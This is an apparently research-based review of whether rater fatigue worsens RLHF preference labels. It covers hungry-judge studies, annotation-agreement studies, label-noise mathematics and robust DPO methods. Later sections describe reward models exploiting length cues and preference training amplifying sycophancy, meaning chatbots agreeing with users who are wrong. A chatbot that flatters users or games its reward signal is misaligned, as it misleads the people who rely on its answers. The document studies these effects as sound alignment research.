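The best-known study of tired decision-makers is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). It covered 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end.

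The researchers suggested that judges tire as they make one decision after another, and then fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where they are. Refusals did take less work. They averaged 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and the written verdicts were about half as long. But nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of the cases wasn't random. People they interviewed said that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the downward trend remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

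Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a subtler objection, which is that a judge who never gets tired could produce much of the same pattern. Glöckner simulated a judge who hears cases in random order, approves 36% of them and stops for a break instead of starting a case that would overrun the hour. Approvals take longer, so fewer of them fit into the time before a break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the approvals would fit, but 46% of the refusals would. The share of approvals among the cases heard at that point is therefore:

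(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

Cases that don't fit in one session move to the start of the next and raise the approval rate there. This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner assumed judges had no such foresight, approvals fell by only about 15 percentage points, and this fall occurred because the original study had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner concluded that the effect was exaggerated but didn't rule it out.

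Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole system using new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and found a weaker version of the pattern, with approvals falling from 60% to around 30% within a session. After they adjusted for the prisoner's record and other factors, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. A prisoner heard tenth would therefore have a chance about 12 points lower than if heard first.

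They also tested the objections. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline occurred both with and without one. Cases at the start of a session didn't take longer, as they should have if judges were saving long cases for after the break. Leaving out the first three or the last three cases made the effect smaller but didn't remove it.

These are good answers, though doubts remain about how the cases were ordered. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended mainly on when lawyers arrived, but officials cited in the 2025 paper said the prison service set it at random. Judges elsewhere don't always behave this way. Meier and colleagues mention a study in which asylum judges were less likely to approve the earlier applicants.

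The effect is probably real, but it is far smaller than the famous fall in favourable rulings from 65% to nearly zero, and it may have more to do with hunger or mood than with fatigue. Nobody can tell whether the later rulings were worse, because there is no record of which prisoners should have been released. A judge who is stricter before lunch may be too strict then or too lenient afterwards. Preference labels have the same problem, since there is no correct answer to which of two poems is better.

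### Which kinds of rating are most at risk

Laboratory studies largely agree on which conditions make a decline more likely. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* stresses monotony and rare targets, and explains that the difficulty comes from having to keep paying attention, even when each decision is simple. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds high workload. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that the decline is larger when items come quickly, or when people must compare each item with something they remember instead of something in front of them. Mackworth's observers declined much less when he told them immediately whether they had caught or missed a signal.

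Rating jobs vary a good deal on these points. The entries below are inferences from how the work is usually organised.

| Condition | Preference rating | Content labelling | Long expert evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | No, every pair needs an answer | Often, if most items are harmless | Sometimes, such as one false claim in a long report |
| Monotony | Moderate, higher with short answers | High | Low |
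| Comparing with something remembered | Partly, as both answers are on screen | Yes, unless the rules are on screen | Partly, as a rubric helps |
| Little or no immediate feedback | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Time pressure | Often | Often | Often, from deadlines |

Lost sleep isn't in the table because it depends more on the rater's life than on the task. A lawyer who writes rubrics after a full day at a law firm may be more tired than a labeller on an ordinary day shift.

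Content labelling is the task most like Mackworth's clock test. Someone who checks thousands of mostly harmless posts for the occasional threat works under nearly every condition on the list, and will most likely miss more threats as the session goes on. If most of the posts are violent, the targets are no longer rare, and distress may be a bigger problem than inattention.

The effect of tiredness on preference rating is harder to predict from this research. Raters don't have to watch for a rare signal, and comparing two answers side by side is easier than comparing one answer with something remembered. But a tired rater, like the judges, still has easy options, such as calling a tie, picking the longer answer or reading only the first paragraph. These habits would push many labels in the same direction, which could do more damage than occasional random mistakes.

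Experts who spend three hours on one evaluation do more varied work, and sleep loss seems to harm reasoning less than it harms simple attention. Their main risk is probably that a lapse in attention makes them miss a sentence in a long document that should have changed the score. A second reader might catch that mistake, but a three-hour evaluation is expensive to repeat.

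## Whether labels get worse as raters work longer

No one seems to have published a trial that assigned some raters to long or night shifts and others to short day shifts, then compared their preference labels. Such a trial would directly test whether tired raters give worse labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the causes of varying human judgements but gives no measurement of its effect. The evidence comes mostly from other kinds of labelling, and it is mixed. Agreement fell sharply in a small student project, while crowd workers stayed accurate for months.

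### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is a study of three undergraduates who labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students, all native speakers, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets and discussing their disagreements, they worked separately through seven batches of 500, and the software logged the time of every label.

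The researchers measured inter-rater agreement with a form of kappa that assumes people who guess would pick every label equally often. With five labels, two guessers would agree 20% of the time. If two raters agree on a share P of the tweets, then:

κ = (P − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2)

Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the seventh. Two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall in kappa came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common convention but doesn't show the decline. In an earlier project, agreement also fell from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but the researchers didn't investigate why.

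Labelling clearly changed during the Setswana project, but long shifts are an unlikely cause. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. At ten seconds each, all 3,565 tweets would take each person about ten hours, spread over ten weeks, and a batch of 500 would take under an hour and a half. Agreement was lowest in the later batches, when sittings were probably shortest because the students spread the work over more of them, with longer rests in between.

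The raters may still have been tired from their other commitments. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Lost sleep would fit this pattern, but so would a lack of interest in tweets during exams. The logs don't record sleep or tiredness, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

The best sign of declining attention is that the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But runs also depend on the mix of tweets. If tweets arrive in random order and a share pᵢ of them gets label i, the average run is:

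1 ÷ (1 − Σpᵢ²)

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so even a perfectly attentive rater's runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets. In a batch with 8% positive, 42% negative and 50% neutral tweets, the average would be 1.8. A modest change in what people were tweeting about could therefore explain the longer runs.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when kappa barely changed, and their speed had levelled off by the time kappa dropped. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

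### Labelling at the same time

Agreement in the Setswana project varied most with how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that students who labelled a tweet at the same time shared a context, including similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases. They recommend that everyone finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

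This may be right, but the timing is hard to separate from the decline over the project. The average gap between first and last label was under a day in the first two batches, when agreement was high, and over 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't compare tweets within a single batch, which would help show whether the gap matters on its own.

The three raters may also have agreed almost perfectly on the 901 tweets because they discussed them. They reached the same tweet within a minute of one another hundreds of times, so they were presumably working through the batch side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. If they did confer, the early figures overstate how well they agreed independently, and agreement later fell partly because they stopped conferring.

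The project had no gold items, so it could measure agreement between raters but not accuracy. A fall in kappa therefore can't show whose labels got worse, or whether anyone's did. High agreement can also be misleading because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, raters who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction. If three tired raters all start choosing the easiest label, their agreement will rise.

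### Crowd workers who stayed accurate

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline. It analysed about nine million annotations that MTurk workers produced over periods of three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours in total, and compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the task.

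| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Average accuracy at start | Average accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An answer counted as correct if a majority of other workers judged it so. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2%. The people who checked answers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy.

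Selection could explain part of this stability. Everyone had a 95% approval rating before they started. Only about a quarter of the people who described images, and about one in 20 in the other two groups, reached 100 tasks.

An experiment in the same paper shows how readily weaker workers leave. Hata and colleagues gave 1,134 people a similar checking task and randomly set the pass mark at 96% or 70%. Only some people could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so people didn't noticeably work harder to meet the higher standard. But 200 of the 267 people who could see their score and had a 96% pass mark quit after falling below it.

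The main analysis compared people with their own earlier work, so selection doesn't explain everything. Someone who began as an excellent worker would still show a decline if months of labelling wore them down. But the analysis leaves out anyone who got worse quickly and quit before their 100th task.

The bigger problem for shift limits is that the study tracks accuracy over a worker's whole time on the task rather than within each day. The halfway point could fall at the start or the end of a day's work. If everyone started each day at 98% accuracy and fell steadily to 94% by the evening, the average over many days would stay at 96% and the graph would be flat. The workers in the study could also stop whenever they felt tired, unlike an employee on a ten-hour shift. The study is good evidence that months of repetitive labelling needn't reduce accuracy when people choose their own hours,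 but it is weak evidence about long shifts.

Effort can also fall without accuracy falling. The image descriptions became slightly more repetitive over time, and about 7% of workers ended up writing sentences that would suit almost any picture. These counted as correct because they were true. Similarly, a rater who always prefers the longer of two answers could pass many quality checks without reading much.

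Differences between workers were much larger than changes over time. A worker's average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone. A comparison of day and night shifts may therefore mostly reflect differences between the workers on each shift, unless the same people work both.

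### Short breaks and the first hour

If fatigue or boredom lowers quality, breaks should raise it. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 270 submissions from MTurk workers. The workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether to merge database entries, or identified the subjects of images. Each task offered at least an hour of work. A third of the workers occasionally got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings, a third got a comic to read, and a third got no breaks.

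Both kinds of break, a comic and a game, led people to rate more Wikipedia articles. For the database entries only the comic helped, and for the images the game led people to quit. Accuracy improved slightly overall, but the change was not statistically significant, and with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a fuller study led by Peng Dai in 2015, the same team again found that short diversions could keep people working longer without changing the quality of their work.

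The breaks may have helped more than this result suggests. They persuaded some people to stay who would otherwise have quit, so the groups with breaks probably had more bored workers later on, yet accuracy still held up. But a comic mainly relieves boredom, so it won't do much for someone who slept four hours.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024) write in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. The study provides very little evidence for this, so it is a weak basis for deciding how often raters need a break. It tested a new labelling tool on ten employees of a technology company. Each labelled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes with the tool and 25 minutes with a spreadsheet, in a session that lasted about 75 minutes including training and interviews. Nobody labelled for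 a full hour, and the researchers measured neither fatigue nor accuracy. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first.

### Raters who contradict themselves

When there is no right answer, researchers can still check whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this with two public datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One person saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different words.

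The researchers think much of this happens because people have no real preference to report. They classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 25 of them, as with the greeting, the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In 14, the rater could reasonably have applied different standards on different occasions, and only four looked like confusion or careless reading. But this classification relies on the content of the exchange, so it can't rule out that some raters scored a greeting almost at random because they were tired.

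The paper analyzes PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

Simulations in the appendix suggest that the effect on verdicts may be smaller. Ghafouri and colleagues compared five-rater panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent or the less consistent raters. The verdict changed for 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts (about 11%) with the more consistent raters, and for 11 with the less consistent ones. The 18.6% figure is very close to the two results combined (28 ÷ 150 = 18.7%), but the researchers don't explain how they calculated it.

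Their definition of inconsistency for this analysis is also unusual. For each rater, they took the variance of the ratings given to prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided it by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's ratings. A high score could mean that the rater is erratic or that the rater distinguishes carefully between mild and serious cases within a theme. Filtering on this score might therefore remove some good raters.

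Raters can be genuinely inconsistent without being tired, and the analysis doesn't cover how long people had been working when they gave each rating. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the main cause, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The checks rule out the most careless raters, but someone who passes one at the start can still be tired 80 prompts later.

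In PluriHarms, age, education, income and politics predicted almost nothing about how inconsistent a rater was. The theme of the prompts accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as differences between raters did. Tiredness changes from hour to hour in the same person, so it could account for some of the unexplained variation, but the study cannot separate it from chance.

### Other reasons for labels to change

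Learning makes fatigue hard to detect because it can improve labels while fatigue makes them worse. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three earlier studies in which crowd workers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. If practice adds three percentage points to accuracy and fatigue takes three away, a company will see no change. It might conclude that its shifts are harmless, even though shorter shifts would have let it keep the gains from practice.

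Räbiger and colleagues analysed labels from 44 students who read tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. They ignored the later labels from the students who had labelled the most, to avoid the effects of fatigue. This was sensible for a study of learning and difficulty, but it left out the labels that could have shown whether fatigue mattered.

The effects of harder items can also be mistaken for fatigue. In the Setswana project, kappa barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised the language, so the researchers concluded that harder tweets weren't the cause. But these measures of difficulty are crude, since a short tweet can be very hard to label if it is ironic. Most disagreements in the project were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and political comment in Setswana is often indirect. Räbiger and colleagues used a richer measure, which combined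 how much people disagreed about a tweet, how long they took and how confident a simple model was about its label. With this measure, though, a tweet that happened to reach several tired, slow raters would look difficult even if it was easy.

A company can't assume that raters who feel tired are doing worse work. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 students took tests that lasted three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. They felt more tired in the longer tests, yet their average performance rose. But people may try harder on an important exam than on their 300th comparison of the day.

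If fatigue is the cause, labels should get worse late in a shift or after too little sleep, and they should recover after proper rest. Other causes would usually leave different traces in the data:

| Possible cause | Effect on the labels | Evidence that would favour it over fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Better and faster, mostly early on | The improvement lasts into the next day |
| Boredom | Worse as a session goes on | Quality recovers when the task changes, even without rest |
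| Changed guidelines | A sudden shift for everyone | The shift starts on the day of the new instructions |
| Harder items | Worse in some batches | Fresh raters struggle with the same items |
| Genuine disagreement | Steady differences between raters | Each rater gives the same label when an item comes up again |
| Weaker raters leaving | A stable or rising average | People's labels were getting worse before they left |

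Several of these can happen at once. A rater in the last hour of a shift may be tired, bored and working on the difficult items that other raters skipped.

Simulations can't show which cause is at work, because the people who build them decide in advance what fatigue does. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a system that chooses who should label each item. Mortágua tested it on simulated annotators whose performance got worse with fatigue, by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. The annotators made fewer errors when the system took their mood and fatigue into account. The system could be a good way to allocate tasks if real fatigue works like this, but the result isn't evidence that it does.

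### Closer to a test of shift length

Researchers outside AI companies can't easily test the effect of long hours on preference labels directly, because they rarely have the raters' working records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose examining finished models instead. They suspect that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer emotionally intense, validating answers, and that models trained on their labels may pick up this style. The paper contains five testable predictions and a plan for an initial audit of publicly available models. This approach is indirect because a model could become effusive for many reasons, including rested raters who like warm answers. Some of the predictions also require data that only the companies have.

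One idea in their paper is that some raters may switch between screening harmful content and comparing chatbot answers, and could carry strain from one task into the other. A labelling firm could check this fairly easily by comparing the same person's preference labels after a morning of violent material and after a morning of ordinary work. This would give evidence about distress, and the same records could show whether labels differ between the second hour of work and the ninth.

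The closest thing to a trial of shift length comes from language testing. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 raters who scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test, under four conditions that differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters scored without stopping. This design is much better than comparing the start and end of a project because it treats the length of the day and the length of each session separately. A firm could change one without the other, for instance by keeping eight-hour shifts but adding breaks.

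Scoring speech is also fairly similar to rating chatbot answers, since both involve judging one open-ended response after another. But examiners apply a common standard, so researchers can compare their scores with scores that experts have agreed on. Preference labels have no such standard, so a trial with them would need another measure of quality, such as whether raters make the same choice when they see the same answers again. The four conditions also varied how long raters worked, not the time of day, so night rating remains untested even in speech scoring.

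## What tired raters' errors do to a trained model

Nobody has shown how much fatigue worsens preference labels, but we can work out what worse labels would do to a model. The damage depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. If tired raters sometimes pick the wrong answer at random, the developer can compensate by collecting more labels. But if they all start to favour longer answers, more labels from the same people will only make the developer more confident in a mistake.

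### From labels to reward scores

Developers usually turn preference labels into reward scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that Lambert calls the backbone of reward modelling. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time when it is one point ahead and 88% when it is two points ahead. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing.

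The formula also gives the gap from raters' preferences. If they prefer A 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. Developers rarely have enough labels on one pair to calculate the gap directly, so the reward model learns from many pairs which features raters tend to prefer.

### Random errors

Suppose that raters record the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever answer is better. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the labels will favour A with probability:

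(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that errors shrink every preference towards 50% by the same factor:

observed − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

A true preference of 70% appears in the labels as 66% when the error rate is 10%, and as 64% when it is 15%. At an error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about the preference.

Smaller differences take more labels to detect. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap half the size needs four times as many. The number of labels needed therefore rises roughly as 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)². If fatigue raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, the developer needs about 31% more labels for the same information:

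(0.8 ÷ 0.7)² = 0.64 ÷ 0.49 = 1.31

The same factor appears in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), a more formal analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a popular method that trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a simplified kind of model, the paper proves that the error of a noise-corrected version of DPO grows no faster than 1 ÷ (1 − 2e) times the square root of d ÷ n, where d measures the model's complexity and n is the number of labels. Keeping that bound fixed as labeling errors increase means multiplying n by 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)².

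Tired raters therefore provide less information per hour than rested ones. Suppose a rater gets 10% of labels wrong in the first eight hours of a ten-hour shift and 15% wrong in the last two. Each late hour provides 0.49 ÷ 0.64 = 77% as much information as an early one, so the last two hours provide about as much as an hour and a half of rested work. A firm could instead end the shift at eight hours and pay a rested rater for an hour and a half. This would save about 5% of the day's wages, but recruiting and training extra raters could easily cost more.

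Random error alone is therefore only a limited reason, on grounds of data quality, to cap shift length. Overtime pay strengthens the case. With the 25% premium that Philippine law requires, the same amount of information would cost 63% more from the late hours than from the early ones.

Labels made late in a shift could also do harm if the developer gave every label equal weight. If rested raters get 10% of labels wrong, fatigue would have to more than triple that rate, to above 30%, before adding a few late labels diluted the data more than it helped.

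The starting error rate matters too, because the same five-point increase is much more expensive when labels are already poor:

| Error rate when rested | Error rate when tired | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 35% | 78% |
| 35% | 40% | 125% |

The lower rows may be realistic. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong when judged against a standard such as experts' choices. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates for public datasets that range from slight noise to nearly 50%. Some of this noise presumably reflects differences in taste rather than errors.

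### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can test these predictions by swapping the winner and loser in some pairs and training on the result. Gao and colleagues did this for a small language model that wrote summaries and held conversations. They used a larger model as the ideal rater and introduced errors into its choices at rates from 5% to 50%. They then measured how often the trained model beat the version from before preference training.

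Each extra ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. The 30-point loss applies only to very noisy data, though later work sometimes quotes it as a general result. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would probably lower the win rate by less than five points.

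More recent experiments show that standard checks can miss the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two sizes of reward model on Anthropic's public preference data with up to half the labels swapped. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the winner fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for winning and losing answers halved once about 16% were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. This fits the formula, in which random errors shrink preferences without reversing them.

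A developer could partly make up for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. But Wu also found that noisier labels made the reward scores depend more on length, and weakening the penalty wouldn't undo that. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. The reward model apparently relied on length, a crude cue, because it had little else to learn from.

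Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, although the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of answers grew.

Errors on close pairs did by far the most damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because tired raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But a tired rater who guessed would still get half of these pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

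*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to give a more reassuring result. Its reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test when trained on clean labels, 0.804 when the researchers randomised a quarter of the labels, and 0.757 when they randomised half. This differs from Wu's result partly because the two studies define bad labels differently. A random label is right about half the time by chance, so randomising half the labels makes only around a quarter of them wrong, whereas swapping half leaves the model nothing to learn.

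### Methods that tolerate errors

Developers can also change the training method. Chowdhury and colleagues adjusted DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. If L is the loss for a label and L′ is the loss for the same label reversed, their method, called rDPO, uses:

((1 − e)L − eL′) ÷ (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the loss on clean labels. But the method assumes that every label has the same known error rate. In practice, developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error, and the rate changes over the day if raters get tired.

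Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate depend on the item instead. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from features such as the length of the answers. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in a public dataset and measured how accurately a small model picked the winner in clean test pairs:

| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
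|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's impressive results came from a test that favoured it. A simple formula based on features of the answers determined which labels were flipped, and FA-DPO then used similar features to look for a pattern in the flips. That also explains how it could do better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. Tired raters' errors might depend more on the time since the start of the shift than on the length of the answers, and public preference datasets rarely include that information.

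Accuracy wasn't a reliable guide to how well the models wrote, either. With standard DPO, the model's answers beat those of its starting version 60% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, and 64% of the time when 40% were.

Researchers continue to improve these methods. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces one that beat the alternatives it was compared with at every flip rate from 5% to 30%. Robust methods can do worse than standard DPO when the labels are good, as they did in one experiment in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). As noise rose in that experiment, the paper's new method overtook standard DPO.

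A simpler option is to discard doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues found that this helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help when errors were spread evenly over all pairs, because the remaining labels were just as likely to be wrong. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that researchers have their priorities backwards and should check whether labels stay the same under equivalent conditions before refining the algorithms. One such check would be to compare a rater's choices at the start and end of a shift.

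### Errors that point the same way

Companies often guard against mistakes by having several people label the same item. If three raters each make 15% errors independently, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

Taking the majority of three labels on each pair costs three times as much as collecting one label, and may be a poor use of money for training. By the measure used above, three labels on three different pairs contain almost twice as much information as one majority vote. Majority votes make more sense for gold items, the pre-checked items that companies use to test raters, because each of those needs to be right.

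Raters' errors may not be independent, though. Suppose that tired raters simply choose the longer answer in 10% of comparisons and judge the rest normally. They are comparing two equally good models, and model A's answer is longer in 70% of pairs. A's share of the votes is then:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 52%

Suppose two models are equally good, but a habit the raters share makes model A win 52% of the votes to 48%. Adding more raters with the same habit makes the result look more certain without correcting it. The split looks like a tie with 100 votes, but with 10,000 it is four standard errors from a tie, which most companies would treat as conclusive.

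That calculation counts every vote. Taking a majority verdict on each pair can make the bias smaller or larger, depending on how clear the choices are. The table shows A's share of wins if each rater's lapses are independent of the others':

| | Every vote counts | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in each pair is clearly better | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Attentive raters are evenly split on every pair | 52% | 53% | 64% |

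A majority vote among three raters can correct for one careless rater when one answer is clearly better, but when the answers are equally good, the attentive votes roughly cancel out and the careless vote decides the result. Modern chatbots often give answers of similar quality, so majority voting could worsen a bias toward longer answers. It also wouldn't help if all three raters were tired enough to skim the same long answers.

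### How training amplifies a small bias

A person who slightly prefers longer answers still often chooses the shorter one. Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so even a small advantage in reward scores can change its behaviour a good deal.

Take two equally good answers that the chatbot is equally likely to write at the start. With the habit described above, tired raters choose the longer one 55% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20 in its favour. If training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of the longer answer by:

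exp(reward gap ÷ λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot gives the longer answer 88% of the time. If only a fifth of the labels come from tired raters, the raters as a group prefer the longer answer 51% of the time, but the chatbot still gives it 60% of the time. Training usually stops short of this optimum, so the effect would normally be smaller.

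Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Training makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. To see how often this is true of sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggested a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of questions.

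The researchers then had the reward model pick the best of several answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on questions where sycophantic answers had scored higher and decreased on those where corrections had scored higher. So training doesn't make every flaw worse, and it can strengthen good habits too.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a bias to test whether preference training would amplify it. They added signatures to chatbot answers and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured answers signed with a woman's name. The model signed with a woman's name half the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards.

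They also used labels from 227 real people, who chose the longer answer about 73% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. Training on those labels made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and a larger model's 68 tokens longer. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of this is bias. The same people favoured formatted text about as strongly, yet training barely changed how often the models used it. So the strength of a bias in the labels isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

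Other comparisons can make amplification look clearer than it is. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the figures for human raters and reward models come from different sets of answer pairs. Human raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used lists or similar structure. Reward models trained on that data chose structured answers 89.5% of the time on the other set. The models disagreed with most people on only about 15% of those pairs, so people mostly preferred the structured answers there too.

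Developers can correct a shared bias if they know which feature the raters favour. Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates how strongly each rater favours a feature the developer names, and keeps that preference out of the chatbot's training. It removed 81% to 95% of the effect of planted biases and, with real raters, about half of the added length. Correcting the wrong feature can backfire. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an older length correction at its published strength, the answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more formatting than before.

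Raters' labels alone can't show whether longer answers are better or all the raters are biased towards them. Ferrara and colleagues suggest settling this with a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased. Rested raters might provide those judgements. If the same raters comparing similar pairs of answers favour the longer one more often in their tenth hour of work than in their second, the change is unlikely to reflect the quality of the answers.

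### The hypothesis about distressed raters

Distress might also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters favour validating answers, which acknowledge emotion at once and put off giving advice. They base this on research suggesting that people judge things partly by how those things make them feel, and that distress makes people seek comfort.

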